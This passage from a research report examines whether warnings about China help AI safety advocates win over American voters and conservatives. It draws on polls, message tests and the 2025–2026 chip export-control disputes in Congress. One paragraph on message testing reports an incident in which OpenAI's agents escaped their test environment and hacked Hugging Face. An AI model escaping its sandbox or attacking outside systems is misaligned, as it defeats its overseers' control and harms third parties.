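In all of these experiments, a Republican who warned about China was saying what people were used to hearing from Republicans. Trump has since moved toward engagement with Beijing, so a Republican senator who calls for tougher chip controls may now be departing from the president's line. Yeung and Xu suggested studying what happens when Republican leaders unexpectedly soften on China. That experiment would be more useful to advocates today than another test of hawkish messages from Trump.

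Agreement between the parties' leaders may also matter more than which of them speaks. Schwartz and Tierney (2025), in *Us And Them*, found that a vivid description of the Chinese threat did not by itself reduce polarization among Americans, but it did when people were also told that policymakers agreed about the threat. That gives advocates a reason to get Warren and Ricketts to back the same chip bill and to publicize that both do. But less polarization doesn't necessarily mean more support for a policy, and the combined message also made people more willing to violate norms on the use of force against China.

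The parties may find it harder to cooperate on policies that ask more of people. In *The Determinates of Security Policy Approval*, Lyells (2024) tested support for bringing back the military draft in response to a threat from China. From this and a study of domestic extremism, Lyells concluded that dislike of the other party affects how much bipartisan support a security policy can attract. A draft requires far more trust in government than a ban on chip sales, which most voters would not notice. Many AI safety rules would fall between the two, since Americans would have to trust federal officials to judge which systems are too dangerous to release.

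## Does mentioning China make voters want AI rules or faster AI?

Mentioning China probably makes some voters want faster AI, but too few to change what most voters want. When pollsters make Americans choose between strict AI rules and a lead over China, most choose the rules, although Republicans do so less often than Democrats. In 2024, one pollster asked people about limits on AI, raised the prospect of China leading in AI, and asked again. Support for limits fell by 16 points but still exceeded support for faster AI. But none of the pollsters randomly chose who would hear about China before answering a question on AI rules, so their results mix the effect of mentioning China with the effects of wording, timing and repetition.

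### Choosing between rules and the lead

In March 2025, the polling firm Change Research asked 2,299 registered voters to choose between strict government rules to make AI "safe and fair", even if they slow innovation, and fewer rules to promote innovation and competitiveness, even if that increases the risk. According to Change Research's *How Voters View AI Safety and Innovation*, 62% chose strict rules and 20% chose fewer. Democrats were the most likely to choose strict rules, but majorities of Republicans and independents did too.

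Those options did not mention China, but in April 2026 the firm asked 2,702 registered voters a version that did. Swartz's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* reports that a majority still wanted stricter rules, even if that might give America's lead in AI to China. Republicans were again less enthusiastic. Swartz writes that more of them wanted regulation than opposed it, which is a weaker claim than the majority the firm reported among Republicans in 2025.

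So mentioning China may have reduced Republican support for the rules, but there are other explanations. A year passed between the two surveys, and Trump, Senator Ted Cruz and Sacks have all argued that regulation could make America lose its lead, so some Republicans may have followed their party's leaders. Republican support for regulation is also modest when China does not come up. In a 2026 poll by the Annenberg Public Policy Center, 77% of Democrats and 53% of Republicans said the government had done too little to regulate AI.

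In a December 2025 Fox News poll of registered voters, 8 in 10 favored a careful approach to developing AI, to manage potential risks to the United States, while 2 in 10 preferred rapid progress to stay ahead of countries like China (Balara, 2025). Majorities of every group favored caution, but Republicans, conservatives, men and people aged 65 and over were more likely to choose speed. The careful option was easy to accept because it mentioned no law or downside. In 2026, Change Research set a harder test by telling people that the rules might cause America to lose its lead. In May 2026, Fox News asked about the public interest and innovation instead, and most voters put the public interest first (Balara, 2026).

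Voters had similar priorities before Trump returned to office. In June 2024, the AI Policy Institute, a nonprofit that advocates more cautious AI development, polled 1,040 Americans and shared the results with TIME. In each party, 75% preferred "taking a careful controlled approach" to moving as fast as possible to be the first country with extremely powerful AI. But the pollsters defined the careful approach as preventing the release of tools that terrorists and foreign adversaries could use against the United States. Someone who cared only about keeping AI from China could choose it, so the 75% includes support for the denial argument as well as for safety.

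Support for caution was lower on another question in that poll, which named China. Half of voters wanted the United States to use its lead to stop every country, itself included, from building a powerful AI system, through safety restrictions and tough testing rules. Another 23% wanted to build powerful AI as fast as possible to outpace China and gain a decisive advantage, and 27% chose neither. The cautious option could also appeal to hawks, because it has the United States using its lead to hold other countries back.

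### Voters want the lead too

Voters who choose rules also care about competing with China. In Change Research's 2025 survey, 65% called preserving America's lead over China in AI a worthwhile goal, including 80% of Republicans, 61% of independents and 53% of Democrats. Many of that 65% must also have chosen strict rules.

Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026) reports a large partisan gap in a June survey of 3,488 adults. Leading the world in AI was extremely or very important to 54% of Republicans and 34% of Democrats, while 14% of Republicans and 29% of Democrats said it was not too important or not at all important. The age gap was even larger: leading was extremely or very important to 56% of people aged 65 and older, compared with 26% of those under 30. Advocates who use the race argument are therefore likely to find older people most receptive,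 and older Republicans are also the most hostile to China in their party.

Many Americans also doubt that the United States has a lead to protect. In the Pew survey, 36% said China was more advanced in developing AI, and 12% said the United States was. Another 18% thought the countries were about equal, and the rest were mostly unsure. Democrats were more likely than Republicans to say China was ahead (43% to 30%). When a pollster asks whether rules are worth losing the lead, some respondents may say yes because they think America has already lost it. Others may conclude that America needs to hurry. Pollsters can't distinguish these two groups with the usual forced-choice question, or learn whether people changed their minds when told who is ahead.

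RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* (2025) reports more hawkish views. That spring, the policy research organization asked 2,000 Americans to rate from 0 to 10 how important it was for the United States to be the world leader in AI. Of those surveyed, 37% answered 10 and 72% answered 6 or more. Concern about China becoming the leader was almost identical, at 38% and 72%. RAND concluded that the public agrees with the Trump administration that AI is a competition America must win.

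The numbers don't fully support that conclusion. The 72% includes people who answered 6, which is barely above the middle of the scale. Counting only 9s and 10s, about 44% put great weight on US leadership, close to Pew's 43%. More importantly, RAND didn't ask what people would give up for the lead, so someone could answer 10 and still want the government to test every powerful model before release.

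RAND found that people who were more familiar with AI cared more about American leadership but were no more or less worried about a Chinese lead. It suggests that worry about Chinese AI comes from people's broader views of China rather than from fears about AI itself. If so, advocates who raise China may be appealing to an attitude people already have, without teaching them why AI is dangerous.

When pollsters ask about each goal separately, more Americans prioritize keeping AI under human control than competing with China. In a poll by the Associated Press and the research center NORC, about 8 in 10 adults said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. About half said the same of promoting innovation, and slightly fewer said it of competing with China, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds*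 (2026). Republicans were more likely than Democrats to rate that competition highly, but most people in both parties wanted human control. One respondent, a science teacher in Utah, said she did not see why China's behavior should stop Americans from being more humane about AI.

The Human Artistry Campaign, a coalition of creative organizations, commissioned a poll with a similar result. Jones (2026), in *AI guardrails more popular than beating China, survey finds*, reports that AI guardrails and copyright protection were more popular than the view that it is important for America to lead China in technology. The coalition had a reason to want that result, because AI threatens the jobs of the actors, writers and musicians it represents. The finding also compares support for separate positions without making people choose between them, so a voter could agree with all of them.

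### Raising China and asking again

The best evidence that the race argument works comes from a 2024 poll by America's New Majority Project, a conservative polling organization. It asked Americans whether they preferred policies that limit rapid AI development or policies that allow it, then asked again after they had considered the threat of China becoming the world leader in AI.

| Preferred policy | First answer | After considering China | Change |
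|---|---|---|---|
| Limit rapid AI development | 66% | 50% | −16 points |
| Allow or enable rapid AI development | 19% | 33% | +14 points |
| Neither or unsure | 15% | 17% | +2 points |

People preferred limits by about 3.5 to 1 before anyone mentioned China and by 1.5 to 1 afterwards. That is a large drop for a single argument, and an AI safety advocate who raised China without steering people toward a specific restriction might accidentally cause the same drop.

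At the start, 66% of Republicans and 64% of Democrats favored limits. Support for rapid development then rose 14 points in the whole sample and 15 points, to 35%, in the group the project calls the New Majority, which it contrasts with a "Left Minority". Voters outside the New Majority must therefore have shifted in the same direction, so the change was not limited to conservatives. This fits the foreign policy experiments, in which warnings about China moved both parties the same way. Asian voters ended up the most supportive of speed, at 41%, but their support rose only 8 points because it started above average.

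Without a control group, it's hard to know how much of the 14-point shift came from mentioning China. Some people may have changed their answer because being asked again suggested that their first answer was wrong, or because they guessed what the pollster wanted to hear. Others may have kept their first answer to avoid looking inconsistent, which would make the effect look smaller than it was. The second question is also worded differently in the project's summary, which refers to enabling "Americans" to develop AI as quickly as possible, and that patriotic phrasing could have added a few points.

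The summary's two other questions about China were not neutral reminders either. One asked whether the Chinese Communist Party (CCP) becoming the world leader in AI was a greater risk to American safety than rapid AI development at home. Overall, 43% said it was, as did 47% of Republicans, 37% of Democrats and 23% of Generation Z. The other asked whether people trusted the CCP to comply with international agreements to limit AI, and 74% did not. If respondents answered these before the repeated question, they had just heard two reasons to doubt that American restraint would work, but nothing about other ways to deal with China, such as export controls.

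Gallup found a shift of the same size on a different subject. In April and May 2025, it asked 3,128 adults whether the United States should develop AI-enabled autonomous weapons. According to Vigers and Lall's *American Views on AI, National Security in 5 Charts*, 39% were in favor and 48% against. When Gallup asked people to suppose that other nations had developed such weapons first, 53% were in favor and 32% against. The share who strongly supported developing the weapons rose by 13 points to 25%.

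Gallup's question referred to "other nations", but Axios' headline, *Many oppose AI weapons — until China builds them*, named China. Readers could easily conclude that Gallup had tested the effect of naming China, which it had not. Respondents might have thought of Russia, Iran or no particular country.

The 14-point rise also doesn't necessarily mean that anyone changed their mind, because the second question describes a different situation. Someone can consistently oppose starting an arms race and support joining one that others have started. The result does show that many Americans' support for restraint depends on what rivals do. AI safety advocates could therefore lose some of their support if a company or politician convinces people that China will not slow down.

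Gallup's research with the Special Competitive Studies Project, a nonprofit that studies how America competes in technology, found that Americans wanted the United States to advance in AI and also wanted rules for safety and data security. Majorities favored government regulation, testing by independent experts and cooperation among countries. Given its focus on competition, the nonprofit probably wasn't looking for evidence of support for regulation.

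### When security is the reason for a rule

Most of the polls so far present China as a reason not to regulate AI. Advocates who use the denial argument instead present foreign threats as a reason to regulate it. In January 2026, the AI Policy Institute asked 2,830 likely voters about several policies of this kind. The table shows the share who supported each policy or goal.

| Policy or goal | All | Democrats | Republicans |
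|---|---|---|---|
| Limit sharing of AI software and hardware with China, Russia and other adversaries | 50% | 45% | 55% |
| Require strong cybersecurity so that foreign governments can't get AI technology | 68% | 68% | 69% |
| Put keeping AI from America's enemies above giving developers freedom to innovate | 69% | 62% | 78% |
| Require safety tests before release, partly to stop adversaries exploiting American AI | 76% | 77% | 76% |
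| Offer legal protection to companies that pass voluntary tests, though China might get ahead | 58% | 58% | 59% |
| Require safety measures on advanced AI rather than leave it unregulated | 81% | 85% | 78% |
| Ban more powerful AI for now rather than leave AI unregulated | 62% | 71% | 58% |

The poll included roughly 960 people from each party, enough to detect gaps of 10 points with some confidence but not gaps of one or two. Republicans were 10 points more likely to support restricting technology exports and 16 points more likely to put denial above innovation. The parties were the same on cybersecurity and safety testing.

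These figures don't support the strategic claim that a security reason will draw more Republicans to AI rules than a plain request would. When pollsters asked people to choose between mandatory safety measures and no regulation, without mentioning foreign adversaries, 78% of Republicans chose the safety measures. When they described a testing bill and mentioned adversaries, 76% of Republicans supported it. Democratic support was 85% on the first question and 77% on the second, so the parties were closer on the testing bill only because Democrats were less supportive. But the questions covered different policies, and only the testing question included opponents' arguments, so I would not conclude much from the drop.

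The bill on legal protection is the only one where the pollsters had opponents warn that China would get ahead. Among Republicans, 22% opposed it, compared with 26% of Democrats. We would expect more opposition from Republicans than from Democrats if the warning worked mainly on Republicans. But nobody saw the bill without the warning, and some Democrats may have disliked it for shielding companies from lawsuits.

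Export controls got the least support, even though the question named China. Support was 32 points lower among Republicans and 16 points lower among Democrats than in the Chicago Council's 2026 question about banning high-tech sales to China. The AI Policy Institute told people that the controls could hurt American companies and push other countries to build their own AI industries, and it let them answer "not sure", which 27% did. The gap suggests that many people support chip controls but not firmly, and that Nvidia's arguments could reduce that support.

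### Testing whole messages

Campaigns tell voters a longer story than a poll question can. In July and August 2026, the research firm Engagious ran two rounds of dial tests with conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women. The script moved from current problems, such as job losses and harm to children, to catastrophic risks, and then to six policies. These included stronger export controls on AI chips, government testing of AI systems, mandatory incident reporting and a "kill switch" for emergencies.

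Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* reports that conservatives were more worried than liberals that rival countries, above all China, would get AI chips and use them against the United States. But some conservative men also feared that if the United States regulates itself, nothing will make China do the same. Both worries come from distrust of China, but the first favors chip controls, as advocates of the denial argument would hope, while the second weighs against domestic rules.

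Most of the men with the second worry supported a binding international agreement. This is surprising, since 82% of Republicans in the 2024 poll by America's New Majority Project did not trust the CCP to comply with such agreements. The word "binding" may explain it, because people can distrust a government and still want a treaty that forces it to comply. The handful of men in the focus group may also not be typical of Republicans. But *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found in an experiment in seven countries, including the United States and China, that people on average preferred international regulation to national regulation, and safety to innovation.

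In the dial tests, the message that helped most with conservatives was about an AI hacking incident, not China. In the first round, Engagious tried to make catastrophic risk believable by citing warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who run AI companies. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. In the second round, the firm instead described how OpenAI's agents had escaped their test environment that summer and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Engagious says this had a "sizable persuasive effect" and that many participants were horrified. Conservatives then grudgingly accepted regulation, and they preferred specific measures to "more regulation" in general.

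The firm changed other parts of the script between rounds, so it can't be sure that the Hugging Face story alone explains the result. It also published no dial scores with these findings, and its write-up suggests it wants to find a message in favor of guardrails. Still, the result gives advocates an alternative. A real incident involving an American company made the danger concrete to conservatives without giving them a reason to want America to go faster.

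The Institute for Family Studies, a think tank that has warned against federal laws blocking state AI rules, tested quotations instead of scripts. *How U.S. Voters Feel About AI Accelerationism* (Toscano and Stone, 2026) describes a survey of almost 6,200 Americans, conducted nationwide and in six mostly Republican states. Respondents read statements by five public figures without learning who had made them, which removed the partisan cue. Sacks's statement called for helping American companies win, cutting red tape, building the most AI infrastructure and being the easiest place in the world to build it. Of the voters surveyed, 35% agreed with it and 21% disagreed.

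Other statements did better. A passage from Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, calling AI a threat to the working man won 44%, and one from Pope Leo XIV asking AI builders to cultivate moral discernment won 60%. The Sacks statement as printed doesn't mention China, though, so its result measures support for the race argument without China in it. Adding China might have increased agreement or reduced it. The statements also differ in subject and tone, and a pope's request for moral care is easier to agree with than a call for any particular policy.

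In October 2025, Trippenbach, Scala and two colleagues ran a larger comparison of messages for *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025). They showed each of 1,063 Americans 15 sets of four messages and asked which message in each set was the most compelling and which the least. The 18 messages covered six themes: children, jobs, inequality, mental health, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk (the danger that AI could wipe out humanity). Messages about jobs and children did best, and those about existential risk did worst.

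None of the six themes was about China, so the study can't show whether a China argument would beat a message about jobs. The closest theme was weapons of mass destruction, which did only modestly well overall but appealed most to Trump voters and the oldest respondents. That is some evidence that security messages can reach conservatives without naming a rival country. The method also only ranks messages against one another, so it doesn't measure how many people each one persuades.

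### Sponsors and wording

Most of these pollsters or their sponsors had a stake in the results. A dispute over a poll unrelated to China shows how that can affect a survey. In 2026, Blue Rose Research, a firm that tests messages for Democrats, published a report on AI and the cost of living. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank sympathetic to the technology industry, attacked the report as a Democratic messaging document in *Polling as Propaganda* (2026).

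ITIF mainly objects that Blue Rose offered false choices. One question asked people to choose between helping American workers, even if that limits technology companies' profits, and giving companies incentives, even if they profit while eliminating jobs. ITIF argues that the question assumes a conflict between workers and companies that need not exist, and that most people will side with the workers.

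The same complaint applies to nearly every forced-choice question about China. Change Research worded its 2026 question as if strict rules might make America lose its lead, and its 2025 question as if strict rules would make AI safe and fair. Many AI safety advocates would reject the first assumption, and many in the industry would reject the second. But people who use the race argument can't easily call the choice between rules and the lead a false one, because their argument depends on it. If voters accept that trade-off and still prefer rules, the race argument has failed to persuade them even though they accept its premise.

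ITIF also accuses Blue Rose of priming, which means putting an idea in people's heads just before measuring their views. It objects to the claim that an economy "already rigged for the elite" is using technology to stack the deck further. That language appears on the opening page of Blue Rose Research's *AI Is Colliding With America's Affordability Crisis* (2026), where the firm presents it as what voters see. America's New Majority Project primed people in the other direction by having them think about Chinese leadership before they answered again. Unlike Blue Rose, it published the answers from before and after, so readers can see how much the reminder changed them.

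A third criticism is about which results sponsors emphasize. According to ITIF, Blue Rose led with the 69% of Americans who think a superintelligent AI would be mostly harmful, and buried the finding that people are almost evenly split between optimism and pessimism about AI's future. ITIF calls the first figure "a science-fiction hypothetical", a judgment that reflects its own position as much as any flaw in the poll. But sponsors on every side do this. America's New Majority Project advises that the threat of China can soften support for restrictions, although half of its respondents still wanted limits. In AI Policy Institute's *New Polling*, a lobbyist for AI legislation cites the January survey as proof that voters want safeguards and want AI kept out of the wrong hands, but doesn't mention the 50% figure for export controls.

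For this reason, the most credible results are those that go against the sponsor's interest. America's New Majority Project worries that limits on AI will help China, but found that people preferred limits by 50% to 33% after hearing about the threat. The AI Policy Institute wants tighter rules, but found only lukewarm support for export controls. The Human Artistry Campaign's poll is less credible because it found what the campaign's members would have hoped for.

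A fairer way to ask is to give people the strongest arguments on both sides before they decide. CISSM, a security studies center at the University of Maryland, did this for several AI rules. One would require companies to tell the government, on request, how they trained AI systems that make important decisions. The argument that this would be government overreach and violate companies' privacy was convincing to a majority, but 74% still supported the rule, including 77% of Republicans and 76% of Democrats. The forced-choice polls suggest that many voters likewise find the argument about the race with China convincing but still want AI rules.

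## How reliably does a hard line on China win over conservatives?

A hard line on China does not reliably win conservatives over, even to chip controls, because most of them see China as a rival but disagree about how to beat it. Republicans who wanted tighter controls lost that fight to the White House in 2025, and their party's leaders backed them only after a spy scandal at Nvidia in the fall of 2026. The conservatives who most want to restrain AI companies at home tend to talk about jobs, family and faith, and some of them reject the China argument outright.

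### Two ideas of toughness

One camp would deny China advanced chips. Brian Mast, the Florida Republican who chairs the House Foreign Affairs Committee, compares selling them to selling weapons. He told his committee in January 2026 that Nvidia could sell as many as it wanted if the chips were only for video games, but "it is about the future of military warfare" (Roll Call, *Chip export bill advances in House Foreign Affairs*, 2026).

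The other camp, which includes Sacks and Nvidia, thinks America wins by getting the world to use its technology. Nvidia has called export controls "misguided", Transformer reports. The camp argues that a ban would give Huawei, Nvidia's main Chinese rival, a protected home market where it could grow, improve its chips and set global standards. The Business Times' *Nvidia’s scandal gives US Congress the mandate to lock in export controls* calls this the best case against the hawks. Supporters of sales add that the revenue pays for the research that keeps American companies ahead. The hawks answer that controls have already slowed China's progress on AI chips, so they are worth having even if smugglers evade some of them.

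Part of the dispute is about how close AGI is. If it is a few years away and would give its owner a lasting advantage, denying China computing power now could determine who gets that advantage. Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI, has dismissed the idea of imminent AGI as a distraction. If he is right, there is no imminent breakthrough to keep China from reaching, and market share matters more.

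An advocate can convince a conservative that China is dangerous without winning their support for restricting chip sales there. The conservative must also believe that China couldn't quickly replace the chips with its own, and either that powerful AI is coming soon or that the chips would greatly help China's military.

### Trump's mixed signals

Trump has sided with both camps, depending on the chip. After months of lobbying by Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, the administration agreed in December 2025 to let the company sell its H200 chips to approved Chinese customers in return for 25% of the revenue. But according to Eastland, Trump has repeatedly said that China should not get Blackwell chips, which are one generation newer, or the still newer Vera Rubin chips.

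His administration has since loosened some rules and tightened others. By May 2026, the Commerce Department had approved the sale of nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips to Chinese buyers, Lau and colleagues report. The buyers included Tencent and Alibaba, both now on the Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies. None of the chips had shipped by then, and Nvidia later halted H200 shipments. In November, the department issued a rule to stop Chinese developers from renting restricted chips in overseas data centers.

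Trump's diplomacy is also hard to interpret. After Xi's visit in September 2026, the two governments agreed to set up a channel on AI safety, as CBS News reported in *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). Within days, Trump said he saw little reason to work with Beijing on AI. A Republican who followed him could support talks with Beijing, sales of older chips and a ban on Blackwell sales, while doubting that the talks were worth much.

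### How Republicans split over the chip bills

The Gain AI Act, the chip measure that Nvidia got removed from the 2025 defense bill, would have given American buyers first claim on AI chips. Warren and Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, sponsored it. The Senate passed it in October 2025, but it was dropped from the final bill amid White House opposition, according to Newsmax's *GOP Rift* (2026). Banks later told Huang at a hearing that Nvidia had spent $5 million and hired dozens of lobbyists to defeat it. Most Republicans stayed quiet when the administration approved H200 sales a few weeks after the measure was dropped.

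That December, Mast introduced the AI Overwatch Act, which would let Congress review and block licenses for chip sales, much as it reviews major arms sales. On January 15, 2026, the day after Trump formally approved the H200 sales, about a dozen conservative influencers attacked the bill. Laura Loomer, an activist close to Trump, called it "pro-China sabotage disguised as oversight". She warned that if Democrats took the House, their leader, Hakeem Jeffries, could approve sales to China. Sacks endorsed another hostile post with the word "Correct", according to Axios (2026), and Mast replied that it wasn't his job to be a yes-man to Sacks or Huang.

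Model Republic's *Right-wing pundits suddenly hate an AI bill* compared the posts and found that eight accounts talked about winning or losing the AI race, seven claimed that the bill would strip Trump of power, and two made the same unusual typing error. Model Republic, a newsletter from the AI company watchdog the Midas Project, suspected a paid campaign because several of the accounts had ties to earlier paid campaigns. It found no proof of payment, and Loomer has denied taking money for her posts. Some Republicans on Mast's committee shared the suspicion. Bill Huizenga of Michigan said people were "literally being paid" to hold these opinions, and Warren Davidson of Ohio blamed influencers working for foreign governments and corporate lobbyists.

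If someone did pay for the posts, they are poor evidence of what conservatives believe but good evidence of what the writers thought would persuade them. The posts claimed that a bill restricting sales to China would help China and weaken Trump. That was misleading, since the bill lets Congress block sales, not approve them, but it shows how easily opponents of chip controls can also use the China argument.

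The committee approved the bill on January 21 by 42 votes to 2. Andy Barr of Kentucky and Rich McCormick of Georgia, both Republicans, voted no without explaining why at the meeting. Darrell Issa, a California Republican, voted present because he thought the bill would make Congress a regulator, a job he said it wasn't good at. The strategic claim is that a security argument can overcome this distrust of regulation. Every other Republican who voted supported the bill, despite opposition from the influencers and Sacks.

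These Republicans, however, presented their vote as consistent with the president's policy. Mast said the bill built on Trump's own limits on chip sales, and Davidson said it carried out Trump's plan. Americans for Responsible Innovation, a technology advocacy group, gave committee Republicans a fact sheet that made a similar case, according to Axios' *Bill to curb chip sales to China advances out of committee* (2026). The group said the bill would support Trump's AI plan by speeding up exports to allies, and that China had admitted it couldn't beat America in AI without better chips.

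At the same meeting, Gabe Amo, a Rhode Island Democrat, proposed adding a statement that selling H200 chips to China endangers national security. The committee rejected it along party lines. Mast objected that the statement ignored the security conditions on those sales. Majorities also often vote down the minority's amendments. Even so, Republicans who had accepted the denial argument as a reason for new powers refused to apply it to a sale that Trump had approved.

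### What changed in November

The bill then needed a vote in the full House, where the Republican majority leader, Steve Scalise, had not taken a position.

By mid-November, Mike Johnson, the Republican House speaker, saw "a developing consensus" for limiting China's access to chips, according to Reuters' *China's access to Nvidia chips in doubt as curbs gain traction* (2026). John Thune, the Republican Senate majority leader, said new limits were very likely. On December 3, Tim Scott, the Republican chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, gave the last approval leaders needed to add the three chip bills to the defense package.

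The hawks had been warning for two years that American chips were reaching China, and the White House had loosened the rules anyway. They gained ground when Republicans had a scandal to respond to. This resembles Engagious' dial tests, in which a real hacking incident moved conservatives more than warnings from AI executives did. The midterms may have helped too, since the Business Times notes that Republican leaders have a reason to write their own version of the rules before Democrats take over in January 2027.

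Republicans also avoided confronting Trump directly by putting the chip restrictions in the defense bill. Darrell West of the Brookings Institution thinks the president would have to sign almost anything in that bill because he wants more military spending and money for the Iran war (Marketplace, *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales*, 2026). A standalone chip bill would be easier for him to veto. The outcome in December is therefore weak evidence that the denial argument can win against an openly hostile president, especially since Trump says he agrees with the bill's central ban on Blackwell sales.

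### What Republican voters say about chips

Ordinary Republicans take a harder line on chip sales than Trump does. The table gives results by party and generation from a May 1–5, 2026 YouGov survey of 1,000 registered voters, published by American Compass (2026), a conservative think tank.

| Group | Ban all sales of AI chips to China | Sell only less advanced chips | Say winning the AI race is important |
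|---|---|---|---|
| All voters | 58% | 33% | 50% |
| Republicans | 67% | 29% | 64% |
| Independents | 55% | 35% | 48% |
| Democrats | 50% | 38% | 39% |
| Baby boomers (born 1946–1964) | 69% | 25% | 60% |
| Generation X (born 1965–1980) | 65% | 29% | 52% |
| Millennials (born 1981–1996) | 45% | 40% | 44% |
| Generation Z (born 1997–2006) | 39% | 49% | 31% |

The last column combines "very" and "somewhat" important. American Compass's summary gives the overall figure as 54%, but its chart and discussion of the results both give 50%.

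YouGov first told respondents that the United States was far ahead of China in advanced AI chips. It then gave an argument for selling the chips to China, that American companies would come to lead the Chinese market, and an argument for banning sales, that America should keep the biggest lead it could. Next it offered a compromise, selling chips a year or two behind the best, with arguments on both sides. Two-thirds of Republicans preferred a stricter policy than this compromise, which is roughly Trump's policy of allowing H200 sales.

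That is probably a better measure than the Chicago Council's 87% of Republicans for a ban on "sensitive" products, because respondents heard arguments for selling. But the pollsters didn't mention that Trump had approved the H200 sales. American Compass also campaigns for a complete ban. The question's opening statement makes it sound as if America already has a large lead that it could lose.

Age made more difference than party. Baby boomers were 30 points more likely than Generation Z to want a complete ban, while Republicans were 17 points more likely than Democrats. Only 122 respondents were from Generation Z, so the margin of error for that group is at least 9 points, but the 30-point gap is much larger. American Compass did not publish separate results by ideology or for young Republicans. Pew found that younger Republicans are much less hostile to China, so they may well be less enthusiastic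 about a ban than the 67% suggests.

The pollsters also asked people who opposed at least some sales to pick the best argument for restrictions. Among those who wanted a complete ban, 44% chose the argument that AI is dangerous, especially in the hands of an authoritarian government, 18% chose the argument that China steals technology from American companies, and 17% chose building the biggest possible lead. Among those who would still sell older chips, 26% chose danger and 29% chose theft. This is somewhat encouraging for AI safety advocates, because supporters of a complete ban most often chose the reason closest to the advocates' own. But that option combined the danger of AI with the danger of the Chinese Communist Party, so it's impossible to tell how many would worry about dangerous AI in American hands.

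American Compass counted 39% of voters as strong China hawks, meaning that they called China a rival or adversary and opposed both Chinese investment and chip sales. Asked what Trump should seek at his coming summit with Xi in Beijing, 55% of these hawks wanted a deal to increase economic cooperation, and 24% wanted a hard line that would separate the two economies. Because the question named Trump, some of them may have been backing his trip more than cooperation itself. Still, voters who agree with every hawkish position an advocate lists may not want a hard line overall.

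### Conservative appeals without China

Some conservatives oppose powerful AI for reasons that have little to do with China. In September 2025, Geoffrey Miller, a conservative psychology professor at the University of New Mexico, spoke at the National Conservatism Conference in Washington about superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human. He began with the risk that it could wipe out humanity, which he had warned about for years. He then said that many people found this risk too speculative or remote, so he spent most of the talk on what would happen if humanity survived.

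He argued that superintelligence would destroy things national conservatives value:

- AI tutors would let technology companies teach children their own values.
- People would lose their jobs permanently, and families would live on welfare paid for by AI companies.
- Young people would prefer AI companions to marriage.
- Developers who had abandoned religion were trying to build a god of their own.

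Miller wanted governments to stop all development of superintelligence through strict laws and international treaties. He brought up China only to answer the objection that China would build it if America didn't. He thought the two countries were racing off a cliff, and that once both understood this, neither would want to cheat on an agreement to stop. So his appeals to family and faith supported a far stricter policy than chip controls, and to defend it he had to argue against the idea that America must race China.

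Others at the conference also attacked the race argument. Michael Toscano, who later co-wrote the Institute for Family Studies survey, complained that the government's case for speeding up AI required people to give up a happier future for their children in order to beat China. Steve Bannon, Trump's former strategist, told the closing session that he didn't want Silicon Valley making decisions for the American people, and the crowd applauded.

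National Conservatism attendees are an unusual audience because they already tend to distrust large companies and rapid social change, and nobody measured whether Miller changed any minds. The Institute for Family Studies survey is better evidence that such appeals reach ordinary conservatives. In that survey, Hawley's warning about working men did better than Sacks's call to help American companies win. But the survey tested agreement with statements, not support for laws.

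An appeal that leaves out China can still make people afraid of foreigners. Miller compared superintelligent AI to immigrants who would take American jobs, refuse to assimilate and multiply faster than the native population. Progressives who dislike hostile talk about China would probably dislike that comparison at least as much.

Populist conservatives have influenced AI policy in Congress, but Trump has overruled them too. Bannon and Representative Marjorie Taylor Greene of Georgia helped defeat the 2025 moratorium on state AI laws. That December, conservative critics failed to stop Trump from signing an executive order aimed at the same laws, according to Axios' *Cacophony of grifters* (2025). Many of the movement's online commentators were busy with other quarrels at the time. Advocates who replace the China argument with one about families therefore still face the risk that Trump will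 overrule them.

Data centers give these conservatives a more local grievance. *Blaming China won't save the Republican Party from an anti-AI voter revolt* (2026), a Washington Examiner opinion piece, notes that large majorities of both parties oppose them. Doug Kelly, who runs the Meta-funded American Edge Project, claimed that Chinese propaganda was pushing Americans to stop building data centers, according to Transformer. A Republican who resents a data center near home is unlikely to find that persuasive.

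AI and data centers were a major factor for most voters in November's midterms, according to an NBC exit poll that Lau and colleagues cite. The result covers all voters, so it doesn't show how many Republicans felt this way, or whether they favored or opposed AI and data centers. People who oppose a nearby data center may not support testing AI models.

### Which policies the denial argument helps

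The denial argument is most likely to win over Republicans when the policy stops China from getting the newest chips. Most Republican voters want at least those chips kept from China, and Trump says he does too. Tracking chips and blocking remote access to them are also promising, because supporters can present both as enforcing existing limits. Rules to protect model weights from spies are promising too, since most Republicans in the AI Policy Institute's poll supported strong cybersecurity.

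Conservatives are harder to win over on sales of older chips. Republican voters in the American Compass survey opposed selling them to China, but Trump approved the sales, most Republican lawmakers kept quiet, and Mast's committee wouldn't call the sales dangerous. Advocates who want to stop those sales are asking Republican politicians to contradict their president as well as be tough on China. The scandal made that easier, but it also gave lawmakers a reason to blame Nvidia instead of Trump, and it is too early to know how long their resolve will last.

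There is little sign that agreement on chips carries over to rules for American developers. Lau and colleagues describe the House's new AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, whose members want to curb AI's dangers without giving up American leadership. It has a Republican co-chair, Nathaniel Moran of Texas, and more than two dozen members from both parties. But when Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, revised the Frontier Act to add audits and broader reporting of safety incidents, her Republican co-author, Jay Obernolte of California, had not signed on by the end of November. The argument for denying China chips gives him no particular reason to, since the new duties would fall on American companies.

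A hard line on China could do advocates the most harm when they seek international agreements. To get limits on superintelligence that bind both countries, they need Republicans to accept some dealings with Beijing. Trump has opened a channel for that, however halfheartedly, and most strong hawks wanted him to come back from his summit with an economic deal. If advocates spend a year telling Republicans that no Chinese promise can be trusted, they will make it harder to win Republican support for the one part of their agenda that Trump has partly accepted.

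## Do warnings about China increase hostility toward Asian Americans?

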